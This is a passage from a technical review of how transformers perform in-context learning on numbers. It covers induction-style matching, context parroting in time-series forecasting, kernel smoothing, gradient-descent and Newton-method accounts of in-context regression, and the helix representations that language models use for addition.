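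A head can also match like an induction head but write something other than the token it attends to, because its OV circuit does not have to copy. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives some evidence that matching and writing should be considered separately. Its method for tracing which training examples promote induction heads worked less well when it scored heads only on matching. An OV circuit could, for example, raise the logit of "23" when the head attends to "11". But this mapping is fixed after training, and the amount the head would have to add to 11 depends on x. It is 12 when x is 10 and 14 when x is 11.

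Several heads together can supply negative weights. The negative name-mover heads in GPT-2 already do something similar with names, lowering the logit of whatever they attend to. For real numbers, the line through the last two examples gives

4 × 11 − 3 × 7 = 23,

so one head could contribute the first term and another the second. The difficulty is that the multipliers 4 and −3 hold only for this query. For a general x they are (x − 2)/2 and −(x − 4)/2, and for other examples they change again. A head can reduce its contribution by sending some attention to the start token, but it cannot exceed the maximum that its OV circuit allows. The method therefore works over a limited range, and the network still has to compute how much each head should contribute. Adding heads of the same sign doesn't solve the problem. Two heads that each copy 11 produce 22, which is nearly right, but if every example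 output were 5, the same heads would answer 10.

Other layers can also transform the numbers before or after attention averages them. If the network already has the slope, 2, it can compute yᵢ − 2xᵢ for each example, which gives 3 every time. A head can average these values, and adding 2 × 10 to the result gives 23. Zuo and colleagues write their local linear prediction in this form, as the linear part at the query plus an average of what the linear part leaves unexplained. Averaging can therefore supply the constant in a linear rule if another mechanism finds and applies the slope. If the slope changes from prompt to prompt, the network has to multiply two quantities that it computes from the prompt. An MLP layer can approximate this product, but a single copying head cannot.

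Classification avoids this problem because the correct label already appears in the examples. If the examples label 3 and 4 "low" and 40 and 50 "high", a head that matches 45 to its neighbours can copy "high". It can also label 1,000 correctly, because the closest example is 50, which is labelled "high".

### Forecasting by copying

The strongest case for matching comes from time series, where patterns often recur. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, tested how well a program can forecast if all it does is copy. They got the idea from Chronos, a transformer that Amazon trained to forecast time series, which often seemed to copy earlier parts of a series. Their method works as follows:

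1. Take the last D values of the series.
2. Measure the distance between this stretch and every earlier stretch of the same length, leaving out the most recent ones.
3. Find the closest match.
4. Copy the values that followed it, and repeat the copied section if the forecast needs to be longer.

For example, take the series 0, 2, 5, 3, 0.1, 2.1, with D = 2. The last two values are closest to the opening pair, 0 and 2, so the forecast begins with the values that followed that pair, 5 and 3. This is a nearest-neighbour method, and Zhang and Gilpin show that it is the zero-bandwidth limit of a kernel smoother whose inputs are stretches of the series.

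They compared parroting with six models trained to forecast series outside their training data, using 135 chaotic systems from fields such as neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, and the Lyapunov time is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Each forecaster received 512 values of one variable and had to predict the next 300, which covered ten Lyapunov times. They averaged the results over every variable and 20 random starting points for each system. Parroting had the lowest forecast error, and its forecasts best matched the distribution of states that each system visits.

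The table gives the mean absolute error at one Lyapunov time for parroting and four of the models, with each series scaled to a standard deviation of one.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Context parroting | 0.23 |
| Chronos | 0.30 |
| Time-MoE | 0.38 |
| TimesFM | 0.44 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.49 |

The errors varied a lot, with standard deviations above 0.2 for every method, but parroting stayed first or second when the team added noise or sampled the systems more or less often. The team also tested heart recordings, electronic circuits, coupled oscillators and a turbulent flow, and parroting was the only method in the top three for all four on every measure. Parroting needed about a millionth of the computation that Chronos did.

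Parroting never predicts a value that the series has not already taken. This matters little in a chaotic system, because the system stays within a bounded region, called its attractor, and keeps returning close to earlier states. But a sequence such as 5, 7, 9, 11 never returns to an earlier value. Parroting would match the last value to an earlier one and predict that the sequence is about to repeat.

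The success of parroting does not show that the models work by copying. TimesFM and Time-MoE, which learn by minimising squared error, clearly do something else, as they tend to flatten out towards the mean. Chronos turns values into tokens and trains on token probabilities as a language model does, and Zhang and Gilpin think this encourages it to preserve the patterns it has seen. But Chronos beat parroting when the context was short, so it must also have other methods. They suggest that it may continue the local trend. The comparison undermines the benchmark more than it undermines any one theory of how the models work, because a model can score well without learning anything about the physics. Zhang and Gilpin recommend tests that copying cannot pass, such as inferring a hidden parameter.

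### Context length and fractal dimension

The accuracy of parroting depends on how closely some earlier state resembles the current one. Suppose that a context of L values samples an attractor of dimension d. The number of earlier states within a small distance ε of the current state is then roughly proportional to L × ε^d. The nearest one lies at about the distance where this number reaches one, so

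ε ∝ L^(−1/d).

The error one step ahead is proportional to this distance on average, so it should shrink at the same rate. Halving the error takes four times as much context on a two-dimensional attractor and 32 times as much on a five-dimensional one. Kernel smoothers have the same weakness in high dimensions.

The dimension of a chaotic attractor is usually fractional, so Zhang and Gilpin estimated it by counting how many pairs of points lie within a given distance and measuring how fast that count grows with the distance. The rates of improvement predicted by the theory matched the measured rates fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 across the 135 systems.

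Zhang and Gilpin suggest that this could partly explain an earlier finding that language models forecast dynamical systems more accurately with longer contexts, and that their errors also follow a power law. The power law is weak evidence for copying, since the errors of many statistical methods fall as a power of the number of observations. A stronger test would be whether a language model's rate of improvement also varies with the dimension of the system.

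### Looking for parroting inside models

Zhang and Gilpin also liken parroting to the work of induction heads, though parroting matches a whole stretch of values at once. They suggest that several induction heads could combine to produce parroting, which would help explain why models trained on text can forecast series of numbers. Akyürek and colleagues found n-gram heads that match several tokens at once, which makes this more plausible. But Zhang and Gilpin compared forecasts and did not examine the models' circuits.

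Bao and colleagues examined the attention heads in Chronos. Its encoder processes the series, and its decoder produces the forecast while attending to the encoder's output. Some of the decoder's heads concentrate on a few earlier points, while others attend widely. In the concentrated heads, the attended point moves forward through the context as the forecast advances, which copying a stretch requires. Parroting survived when the team removed the diffuse heads, but removing a single concentrated head could break it.

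This is causal evidence that particular matching heads produce the behaviour, but it does not establish that they form an induction circuit, which would also require previous-token heads and OV circuits that copy.

Parroting should fail when the past is misleading, and Chronos does fail in such cases. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) compares it with Chronos-Bolt, a variant that takes in values as real numbers instead of tokens. On a perfectly regular sine wave, Chronos was more accurate because it copied. In a second test, the wave's amplitude changed over time, so that the end of the context resembled the beginning, where the wave had been growing. Chronos matched the end to the beginning and did worse than Chronos-Bolt, which relied mainly on recent values.

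*Noise Titration* (2026) reports a similar weakness on a larger scale. General-purpose forecasting models did worse on chaotic systems when the parameters drifted or the system switched between regimes, and a specialised model called FERN beat them by a factor of ten to a hundred. The gap was much narrower on smoother or more regular series. The paper interprets this as a failure of parroting. The results fit that interpretation but don't show that the models were copying, because any method that assumes the future resembles the past would have the same difficulty.

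Transformers can also do more with a match than copy it. Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026), in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, trained small two-layer transformers, each on a series from a single system, and tested them on new systems. They concluded that the transformers estimated a transfer operator, which gives the probability of moving from each state to every other state. The model receives only one variable, so it must represent a state by several consecutive values. Systems with more dimensions need more values, and the number of past values that best described the transformer's predictions rose in proportion to the new system's dimension. The slowest patterns in the transformer's implied transition probabilities also matched those of the true system.

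The researchers present this as a strategy beyond parroting, and it is more powerful because it draws on many earlier stretches instead of following only the best match. It is still a form of matching, since the transition probabilities come from counting what followed similar states, so it would not help with a rule whose answer lies outside everything the model has seen. The evidence comes mainly from comparing predictions and attention patterns, which is weaker support for a claim about the mechanism than an ablation would be.

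A model can also forecast from a context without matching. In *Test-Time Forecasting* (October 2026), Lai, Bao and colleagues showed that a looped attention layer without softmax can fit a linear rule for the next state by least squares. They also wrote that little was still understood about how in-context learning arises in models that forecast continuous values.

### Kernel smoothing in language models

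The evidence that language models behave like kernel smoothers comes mostly from classification. *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) begins with a theoretical argument that models text as the output of a system that moves between hidden states, with a different starting state for each task. An ideal statistical predictor's predictions for such text would approach those of a kernel smoother as the number of examples grows. Some error would remain, depending on how far the task differs from the training text.

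They then tested whether GPT-J makes its predictions this way. For each of its 448 heads, they weighted each example's label by the attention the final token gave that example, then added up the votes. On a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, the votes from the best head agreed with the model's answer 89.2% of the time. On five other datasets, the best head for each agreed between 63% and 84% of the time. The heads that did well tended to attend to examples that, read on their own, would lead the model to make predictions similar to those for the new text.

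The agreement is impressive for a calculation that uses a single head, but choosing the best of 448 will have raised it somewhat. The experiment is also correlational. A head could attend to the relevant labels without causing the model's answer, and Han and colleagues did not ablate any heads to check. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why changing the order of the examples changes a language model's answers, since a kernel smoother's output doesn't depend on order. Nor does it explain why language models can do fairly well when the example labels are random, which should make a vote based on those labels unreliable.

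Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence about numbers in *Density estimation with LLMs*. They gave Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral up to 200 two-digit numbers drawn at random from a hidden distribution, with no instructions, and recorded the models' predictions for the next number. Because the models wrote one digit at a time, the team combined the probability of each tens digit with the probabilities of the units digits that could follow it, which gave a probability for every number from 0 to 99. As the models saw more numbers, their predictions moved closer to the hidden distribution.

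Kernel density estimation, a close relative of the kernel smoother, estimates a distribution by placing a small bump of probability on each observed value and adding up the bumps. Liu and colleagues fitted a version with two adjustable parameters, the width and shape of the bump, to the predictions of Llama 2 13B, and it fitted closely for smooth, flat and irregular distributions. As the prompt gained more numbers, the width shrank faster than the standard formula gives, and the shape changed from a very sharp peak with long tails towards a more ordinary curve. The model therefore began by giving extra probability to the exact numbers in the prompt and spreading a little widely over the rest.

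The team refitted both parameters after every new number, which gives the description a lot of freedom, but it still failed to imitate another standard method that counts how many values fall in each bin. Liu and colleagues propose that language models contain "dispersive induction heads", which make both the observed number and its neighbours more likely, but they did not look for these heads. If they exist, either their OV circuits must do more than copy tokens or later layers must spread the probability. Either would let a model give weight to a number that is missing from the prompt, as long as it is close to numbers that are there.

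### Which numerical tasks matching explains

Matching accounts well for tasks in which similar cases have already appeared and their outcomes are a good guide to the answer. These include labelling numbers, estimating the distribution behind a list of numbers, forecasting a series that returns to earlier states, and filling in a smooth function between closely spaced examples. The language models that Akata and colleagues tested on noisy functions may have been filling in functions this way. Chronos also provides causal evidence for matching in forecasting. For language models, the evidence is how well a kernel describes their predictions, and nobody has yet traced a circuit that smooths over numbers in this way.

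A linear rule is a harder case, and whether averaging can give the right answer depends on where the query falls. At x = 3, the smoother with the narrower bandwidth predicted 8.60, which rounds to the correct answer of 9. A model that answers 9 may therefore have found the rule or may only have averaged nearby outputs. At x = 10, the rule gives 23, but no average of the example outputs exceeds 11, so a model that reliably answers such queries correctly must be doing more than averaging.

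## The case that transformers run a regression algorithm

A model that fits y = 2x + 3 to its examples can extend the rule to any x. Transformers trained only on regression appear to fit linear rules this way. Their predictions come close to those of least squares. In the smallest networks, researchers have matched the trained weights to an algorithm that improves its coefficients step by step, but they still disagree about which algorithm larger networks use.

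### Learning linear functions from a prompt

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters on linear functions of 20 inputs. For each prompt they drew 20 random coefficients, then made each example by drawing 20 random inputs, multiplying each by its coefficient and adding the results. The functions had no constant term, but a rule such as y = 2x + 3 fits this form if an extra input always equals 1 and has a coefficient of 3.

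Twenty noise-free examples are enough to determine 20 coefficients, so least squares makes no error from that point on. The transformer's squared error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. Averaging the outputs of the nearest examples did far worse, as did estimating the coefficients by multiplying each example's inputs by its output and averaging the results.

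Garg and colleagues calculated that the model was more accurate than it would have been if it had memorised functions during training and picked the one that best fitted each prompt. It saw 32 million sets of coefficients, but even the best of these would leave an error of about 0.2 on a new function, more than 300 times the model's error. They also trained a model on only 10,000 sets, and it did almost as well, although the best of those sets would have given an error of about 0.5.

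Another test placed the query far from all the examples, so that its nearest neighbours would be misleading. The examples in a prompt all had the same pattern of signs (the first input variable always positive, the second always negative, and so on), while the query had a different pattern. The model's error was 0.062 after 20 examples and 0.004 after 40, which is worse than on ordinary prompts but much better than a nearest-neighbour method could do.

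The model was less reliable when the inputs were larger or smaller than in training. Tripling all the inputs raised the error after 40 examples to 0.58, and dividing them by three raised it to 0.30. Least squares would still be exact in both cases. The model therefore approximates least squares only over the range of numbers it saw in training.

### Which method the predictions resemble

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared a similar transformer with several textbook methods on functions of eight inputs. The transformer's predictions were very close to those of least squares for almost any number of examples, and much further from those of nearest neighbours.

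The most informative prompts have fewer than eight examples, because many sets of coefficients then fit perfectly and different methods give different answers. Suppose a function has two inputs, and in the only example, inputs of 1 and 1 give 4. The coefficients could be 4 and 0, 1 and 3, or 2 and 2. The standard version of least squares gives the set with the smallest sum of squares, which here is 2 and 2. The transformer's predictions matched those of this method.

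With noisy examples, the best method is ridge regression, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. For a rule y = wx with one input, the ridge estimate is

w = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + λ).

Given the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, least squares (λ = 0) estimates a coefficient of 10/5 = 2, while ridge regression with λ = 1 estimates 10/6, or about 1.67. The ideal λ is the noise variance divided by the variance of the coefficients. At every noise level Akyürek and colleagues tried, the ideal λ was the one that best matched the transformer's predictions.

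The algorithm that best matched the networks' behavior also changed with depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, even without noise, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares. Transformers may therefore not all use the same algorithm for regression.

The team trained probes on a network that had learned functions of four inputs. The probes could recover the totals Σxᵢyᵢ, one for each input, from around layer 7 and the least-squares coefficients from around layer 12. A regression algorithm would have to compute them in this order, because the coefficients depend on the totals.

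However, the probes give only weak evidence about the algorithm. Small neural networks recovered both quantities better than linear probes did, so the transformer does not store them in the simple form that the team's theoretical constructions use. A neural probe can also do some of the calculation itself. To check for this, the team probed a transformer trained on functions whose coefficients never changed. The probes recovered the totals much less well from that transformer, which suggests that the main result did not come entirely from the probe's calculations. But the team did not alter the encoded coefficients to see whether the prediction changed to match, so the experiment does not show that later layers use them.

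### A gradient step in one attention layer

A specific mechanism came from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Gradient descent starts with a guess and repeatedly changes it in the direction that reduces the error. For a rule y = wx, let the error be

L(w) = ½ Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

Its gradient is Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. Starting from w = 0, one step of size η therefore gives

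w = η Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ,

and the prediction for a query x is

ŷ = wx = Σᵢ (η xᵢx) yᵢ.

This has the form of an attention head's output. The head reads yᵢ from each example and gives it the weight ηxᵢx. A QK circuit can compute this weight because xᵢx is the product of a key and a query. With several inputs, the dot product xᵢ·x replaces xᵢx. The head differs from a standard one only in using the scores directly as weights, without a softmax. Researchers call this linear attention.

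Take the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, a query of 3 and a step size of 0.2. The attention weights are

0.2 × 1 × 3 = 0.6 and 0.2 × 2 × 3 = 1.2,

and the output is

0.6 × 2 + 1.2 × 4 = 6.

This is the right answer for y = 2x, and it lies outside the range of the example outputs. A softmax head that copies the outputs could not exceed 4, because its weights are positive and sum to 1. The weights here sum to 1.8, and they can also be negative. For a query of −3, they are −0.6 and −1.2, and the output is −6.

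A single step gives the least-squares slope, Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ², only if the step size η equals 1/Σxᵢ², as it does here, where both are 1/5. Training sets one step size for all prompts, but Σxᵢ² changes from prompt to prompt. The layer cannot adjust for this because it can multiply numbers from the prompt but cannot divide by them. With the examples 1 → 2 and 3 → 6, the same layer would give a slope of 4 and answer 12 instead of 6.

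Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear-attention layer on functions of ten inputs and compared it with this construction. The trained layer's predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best fixed step size. The weights also matched after a simple correction for scale, and a layer with the average of the trained and constructed weights had the same loss as either. When the inputs were larger than in training, the trained layer and the construction got worse in the same way. This is stronger evidence than Akyürek and colleagues had, because it covers the weights as well as the predictions.

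A single gradient step is a poor way to do regression, though. Averaging the products of inputs and outputs, the simple estimate that did badly in Garg and colleagues' experiment, is the same as taking one gradient step starting from zero. Their 12-layer transformer must have been doing something better.

### Repeating the step

Deeper networks can take more steps without storing the slope, because each layer can subtract from every example output the part its own step explains and leave the remainder for the next layer. The query position starts at zero and goes through the same subtraction, so it ends up holding the negative of the prediction. The table shows this for 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 with a step size of 0.1.

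| Layers | Slope so far | Remainders of 2 and 4 | Prediction for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

Each layer halves the remaining error. This correction of earlier errors is the main difference between the regression account and matching. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that a single step from zero is also a form of kernel smoothing, with weights that need not sum to one. They argue that the smoothing view fails for deeper networks because later layers fit the error that earlier layers leave.

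Trained networks with two or more linear-attention layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. A variant called GD++ described them well. It also changes the inputs at each layer, shrinking them most in the directions where they vary most, so that one step size suits all directions better. For a network that applied the same layer twice, both the predictions and the weights matched GD++. For a network with five separate layers, the predictions still matched almost perfectly once the researchers had tuned its settings for each layer, but the simple comparison of weights no longer worked, so the evidence about the mechanism is weaker for deeper networks.

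The same scheme extends to curves if an MLP layer first turns the inputs into more useful features. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a network with one MLP and one linear-attention layer on sine waves of varying height and phase. Its predictions were very similar to those of an MLP whose output layer had been updated by one gradient step on the examples.

### Joining each input to its output

The construction needs xᵢ and yᵢ at the same position, because the head has to compare the query with xᵢ and read yᵢ. An ordinary prompt puts them at separate positions, but von Oswald and colleagues proved that one attention layer can bring them together by copying from the neighbouring position.

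A two-layer network trained on prompts with separate inputs and outputs reached the loss of one gradient step, not two, which suggests that the other layer was pairing each input with its output. Just before the loss fell, the first layer's output at each position became sensitive to the next token but not to the others. Training failed when both layers used linear attention. It worked only with softmax attention in the first layer, probably because softmax makes it easy to pick out a single position.

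In this experiment, the network could copy each output back to the position of the input before it. A language model cannot attend to later tokens, so it would have to copy each input forward to the output's position, as a previous-token head does in the induction circuit.

Von Oswald and colleagues go further and suggest that an induction head can be understood as a special case of gradient descent. To see why, treat each token and the one after it as an input and its output, and represent different tokens by unit vectors at right angles. The dot product xᵢ·x is then 1 when an earlier token matches the current one and 0 otherwise, so one gradient step gives

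ŷ = η × (the sum of the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one).

For the sequence A B C A, this is η times B, which is what an induction head would copy.

The equivalence is correct, but we learn more from it about gradient descent than about induction heads. If the inputs have nothing in common, one gradient step just looks up the matching example. The step becomes regression when the inputs are quantities, so that doubling the query doubles every attention weight. A network with an induction circuit therefore already has the right connections for a gradient step, but it also needs vectors whose dot products reflect numerical size and a way to overcome the limits of softmax.

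### What softmax changes

Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head could not match one gradient step, but that two heads came much closer. When s is small, exp(s) is approximately 1 + s, so a softmax head with small scores gives every example nearly the same weight, adjusted slightly in proportion to its score. A second head with scores of the opposite sign helps because subtracting its output cancels the equal part and leaves something close to linear attention.

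Suppose that one head has scores of 0.1xᵢx and the other −0.1xᵢx. For the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a query of 3, the heads' averages are 3.149 and 2.851. Both lie between 2 and 4, as they must. But if the OV circuits multiply them by 20 and −20, the total is

20 × (3.149 − 2.851) = 5.96,

which is close to the correct answer of 6. The approximation fails for large queries. The same heads answer 11.65 instead of 12 when x is 6, and only 36.2 instead of 60 when x is 30. Since the two averages can never differ by more than 2, the total can never exceed 40.

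Trained networks do learn this arrangement, as He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, found. They trained one-layer softmax networks on noisy examples of functions with five inputs, with each input already joined to its output. After training, only two numbers mattered in each head h, a scale ωₕ for the attention scores and a scale μₕ for the output:

ŷ = Σₕ μₕ Σᵢ yᵢ exp(ωₕ xᵢ·x) / Σⱼ exp(ωₕ xⱼ·x).

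| Network | ω | μ |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.52 | 1.42 |
| Two heads | 0.13 and −0.13 | 3.5 and −3.5 |

The single head is a kernel smoother with its output scaled up. The pair has much smaller scores and larger outputs of opposite sign, as the cancellation requires. The pair's predictions were close to those of one gradient step and more accurate than the single head's. Networks with more heads learned almost the same predictor, spread across the heads, sometimes with one head inactive. The pattern appeared early in training and lasted until the end.

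Two heads of opposite sign can thus produce answers beyond the range of the examples without computing a new multiplier for each query. Softmax also has an advantage over linear attention. The sum in linear attention grows with the number of examples and needs rescaling, but softmax divides by the total over all the examples, so the networks still worked with more examples than they had seen in training. However, these networks take only one step, and the team found them less accurate than the best ridge regression.

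### Faster methods than gradient descent

Deep softmax networks improve from layer to layer faster than gradient descent can. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that these networks use a second-order method, which takes account of both the gradient and how it changes.

Their main comparison is with iterative Newton's method, which solves the problem of division. With one input, least squares needs the reciprocal of S = Σxᵢ². The method starts with a guess M and repeatedly replaces it with

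2M − M²S.

This uses only multiplication and subtraction, and it converges to 1/S from a suitable starting point. For the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, S is 5 and the slope is 10M. Both methods in the table start from a slope of 1, and the table shows their predictions for x = 3, where the correct answer is 6.

| Updates | Gradient descent, step size 0.1 | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
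| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 3 | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| 4 | 5.813 | 5.9999 |

Gradient descent halves the error each time. Newton's method squares the relative error, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles.

Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on Garg and colleagues' task with 20 inputs. They fitted a new output map to each layer to see what the network would predict if it stopped there. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer improved the predictions by about as much as three updates of Newton's method, and some layers improved them as much as hundreds of steps of gradient descent. When the inputs varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others, the transformer performed about as well as Newton's method after 21 updates, whereas gradient descent needed around 2,000 steps.

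These results rule out the idea that each layer of a deep softmax network performs one plain gradient step. They are weaker evidence against the account of von Oswald and colleagues, whose deeper networks had already outperformed plain gradient descent and whose GD++ also corrects for uneven inputs. Fu and colleagues also cite later research reporting that a variant of gradient descent can mimic Newton's method. They don't insist that the layers use Newton's method in particular, because another fast method matched the layers in a similar way.

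They also proved that a transformer can perform k Newton updates with k + 8 layers. A 12-layer network built this way could perform only four updates, but the trained network matched 21, so it does not follow the construction. The proof also uses a different kind of attention, which has no softmax and can attend to later positions.

*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a small linear-attention transformer that does the division directly, using layer normalisation, to compute the least-squares answer for a single input. When the same network was trained several times, one run may not have used layer normalisation this way, so networks of the same design can apparently learn different solutions. The paper also describes the evidence that training produces gradient descent as unclear.

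*In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (November 2026), a follow-up, describes a similar construction and reports that a trained network uses it. The network learned to reproduce least-squares answers under a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The follow-up acknowledges that the earlier trained network was not fully explained. Researchers are therefore only beginning to read a complete exact solution out of trained weights, even for a rule with one input.

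### Whether training finds the algorithm

In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023), Ahn and colleagues study which weights are best for the task, not just which algorithms a transformer could run. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that the optimal one-layer linear transformer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses different step sizes in different directions.

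Whether training reaches the optimum is a separate question. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites a proof that it does for a linearised attention layer, assuming that training uses the average loss over all possible data. It also cites evidence that a layer that stores its query and key matrices separately can learn very differently from one that stores only their product, even though both can represent the same function.

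*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that, from a suitable small starting point, the linear-attention model only learns how much to scale the inputs along a fixed set of directions. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) more realistically assume a limited number of training examples. They solve exactly for how the weights of a single linear head change, and use the solution to describe when the head memorises and when it generalises. These results, like the comparison of weights by von Oswald and colleagues, are most secure for a single layer.

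### How the training functions shape the method

The resemblance to least squares also depends on the training data. Garg and colleagues drew coefficients from a bell curve centred on zero, and least squares is the best possible method for such functions when there is no noise. When they instead trained a transformer on functions in which only three of the 20 coefficients were nonzero, it needed far fewer examples than least squares and performed almost as well as Lasso, a method designed for such cases.

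One possible explanation for all these results is that the network approximates the ideal Bayesian prediction. This prediction averages the answers of all possible functions, with more weight on functions that were common in training and fit the examples well. In *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, Ahuja, Panwar and Goyal (2023) found that transformers behaved this way for several kinds of linear and nonlinear function. When the examples were ambiguous, networks trained mainly on slowly varying curves tended to predict slowly varying curves, but networks trained equally on all frequencies showed no such bias.

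The Bayesian account describes what the network computes but not how, so it is compatible with either gradient descent or Newton's method. It also makes a prediction that is wrong. Suppose a network was trained only on slopes of 1, 2 and 5, and the prompt contains 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, which follow a slope of 3. With noise of variance 1, an ideal Bayesian predictor would put almost all its weight on a slope of 2, the closest of the three. For x = 6 it would predict 12, while least squares would predict 18.

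In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós and colleagues varied the number of functions used in training. With up to about 64 functions, the transformer behaved like the Bayesian predictor and could not learn new ones. With many more, it stopped matching that predictor and could learn functions it had never seen. For a smaller network, the change came at about 2,900 functions, and beyond that it learned much as it did with an unlimited supply. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorising to generalising across several tasks, including linear regression.

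Generalization depends on how different the functions are from one another, as well as how many there are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) treated each function's ten coefficients as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained networks only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When that angle was less than about 120°, the networks did well only on directions like those in training. At larger angles, they did about equally well on every direction, including those nearly opposite the fixed one.

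This is less surprising than the angle makes it seem, because in ten dimensions about 94% of directions lie within 120° of any given one. Still, the most distant test directions were at least 55° from anything in the training data, and a Bayesian predictor whose prior covered only the training range could never have chosen them. Specialising also helped the networks trained on narrow ranges, which beat least squares on familiar functions when the prompt had few examples.

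Goddard and colleagues trained another 480 networks, varying both the number and the spread of the training functions. Networks trained on too few functions only memorised them. Those trained on many similar functions could learn new ones of the same kind, and those trained on many varied functions could learn any linear function.

The arrangement of the training functions can also make up for directions missing from training. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, proved that one linear-attention layer trained on functions from several distinct low-dimensional groups can learn functions lying between those groups, even if none appeared in training. When the training functions come from a single bell-shaped distribution instead, performance depends on how far the new function lies from the training directions.

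### Why matching predictions is not enough

Two networks can agree on ordinary prompts and still use different methods. Adversarial prompts, whose examples are changed slightly to cause the largest possible error, can reveal the difference. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites a study of linear regression in which changes that caused large errors in one transformer often didn't do so in another that differed only in its random starting point. The changes also transferred poorly between transformers and standard regression algorithms. If the transformers were running least squares in the same way, they should share its weaknesses.

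A perfect score on familiar problems also doesn't show which method a model uses. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) analyses a linear transformer that works out the coefficients by applying the same layer repeatedly. Training it with more repetitions made it more like a general gradient-descent solver and improved its results on unfamiliar problems, even when its error on familiar ones was already zero.

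The evidence for a regression algorithm is therefore stronger for one-layer networks, where the weights show how attention can carry out a gradient step. For networks with many softmax layers, like the one that Garg and colleagues trained, the evidence is mostly that their predictions improve as a fast regression method's would. Identifying the circuit would require interventions, such as patching an encoded coefficient and checking whether the predictions for all queries change to match.

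## How language models copy operands and add them

A language model that has worked out the rule y = 2x + 3 still has to apply it. For x = 6, it has to double 6 to get 12, then add 3 to get 15. Researchers have mostly studied this kind of calculation with prompts that state the problem outright, such as "12 + 3 =". In these prompts, attention heads bring information about the two numbers to the final position, and MLP layers there compute the answer.

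### From the operands to the answer

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced this division of labour by patching four language models. They ran each model on a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one attention head or MLP layer at one position with its output from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =".

In Llama 3 8B, only a few attention heads had much effect, and each copied information from one operand or the operator to the equals sign. The first MLP layer mattered at the operands and operator, while the middle and late MLP layers mattered at the equals sign. Linear probes could read the answer accurately only at the equals sign, from layer 16 of 32 onwards. Replacing everything outside this circuit with its average output preserved 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer.

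These heads copy in a looser sense than an induction head does. They have to pass on information about the operands that later layers can use, since raising the logit of 226 or 68 would not help. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined this information in Llama 3.1 8B by training a replacement for its attention layers, made of thousands of simpler heads that each write along a single direction. For "36+62=", three of these heads encoded the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more heads encoded 62 in the same way.

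### Numbers as angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a more geometric account. They recorded GPT-J's residual stream after the first layer for every number from 0 to 360 and used a Fourier transform to look for repeating patterns. The recorded vectors had strong components that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, the vectors also had a component that grew roughly in proportion to the number.

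Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100 and modelled the vector for a number a as a linear map of nine quantities. One is a itself, and the other eight are

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each pair places numbers around a circle, with one full turn every T numbers. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, so the whole structure is called a generalised helix.

Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. Take 12 + 3, the last step of y = 2x + 3 when x is 6. At period 10, each unit is worth 36°, so 3 is at 108° and 12 is at 432°, which is the same as 72°. The angles add up to 180°, the position of 5, so the answer ends in 5. The network has cosines and sines instead of angles, but it could combine them using the identity

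cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

For angles of 72° and 108°, the formula cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b gives 0.309 × (−0.309) − 0.951 × 0.951 = −1, the cosine of 180°. Each term multiplies a value from one operand by a value from the other, and an MLP layer can approximate this multiplication.

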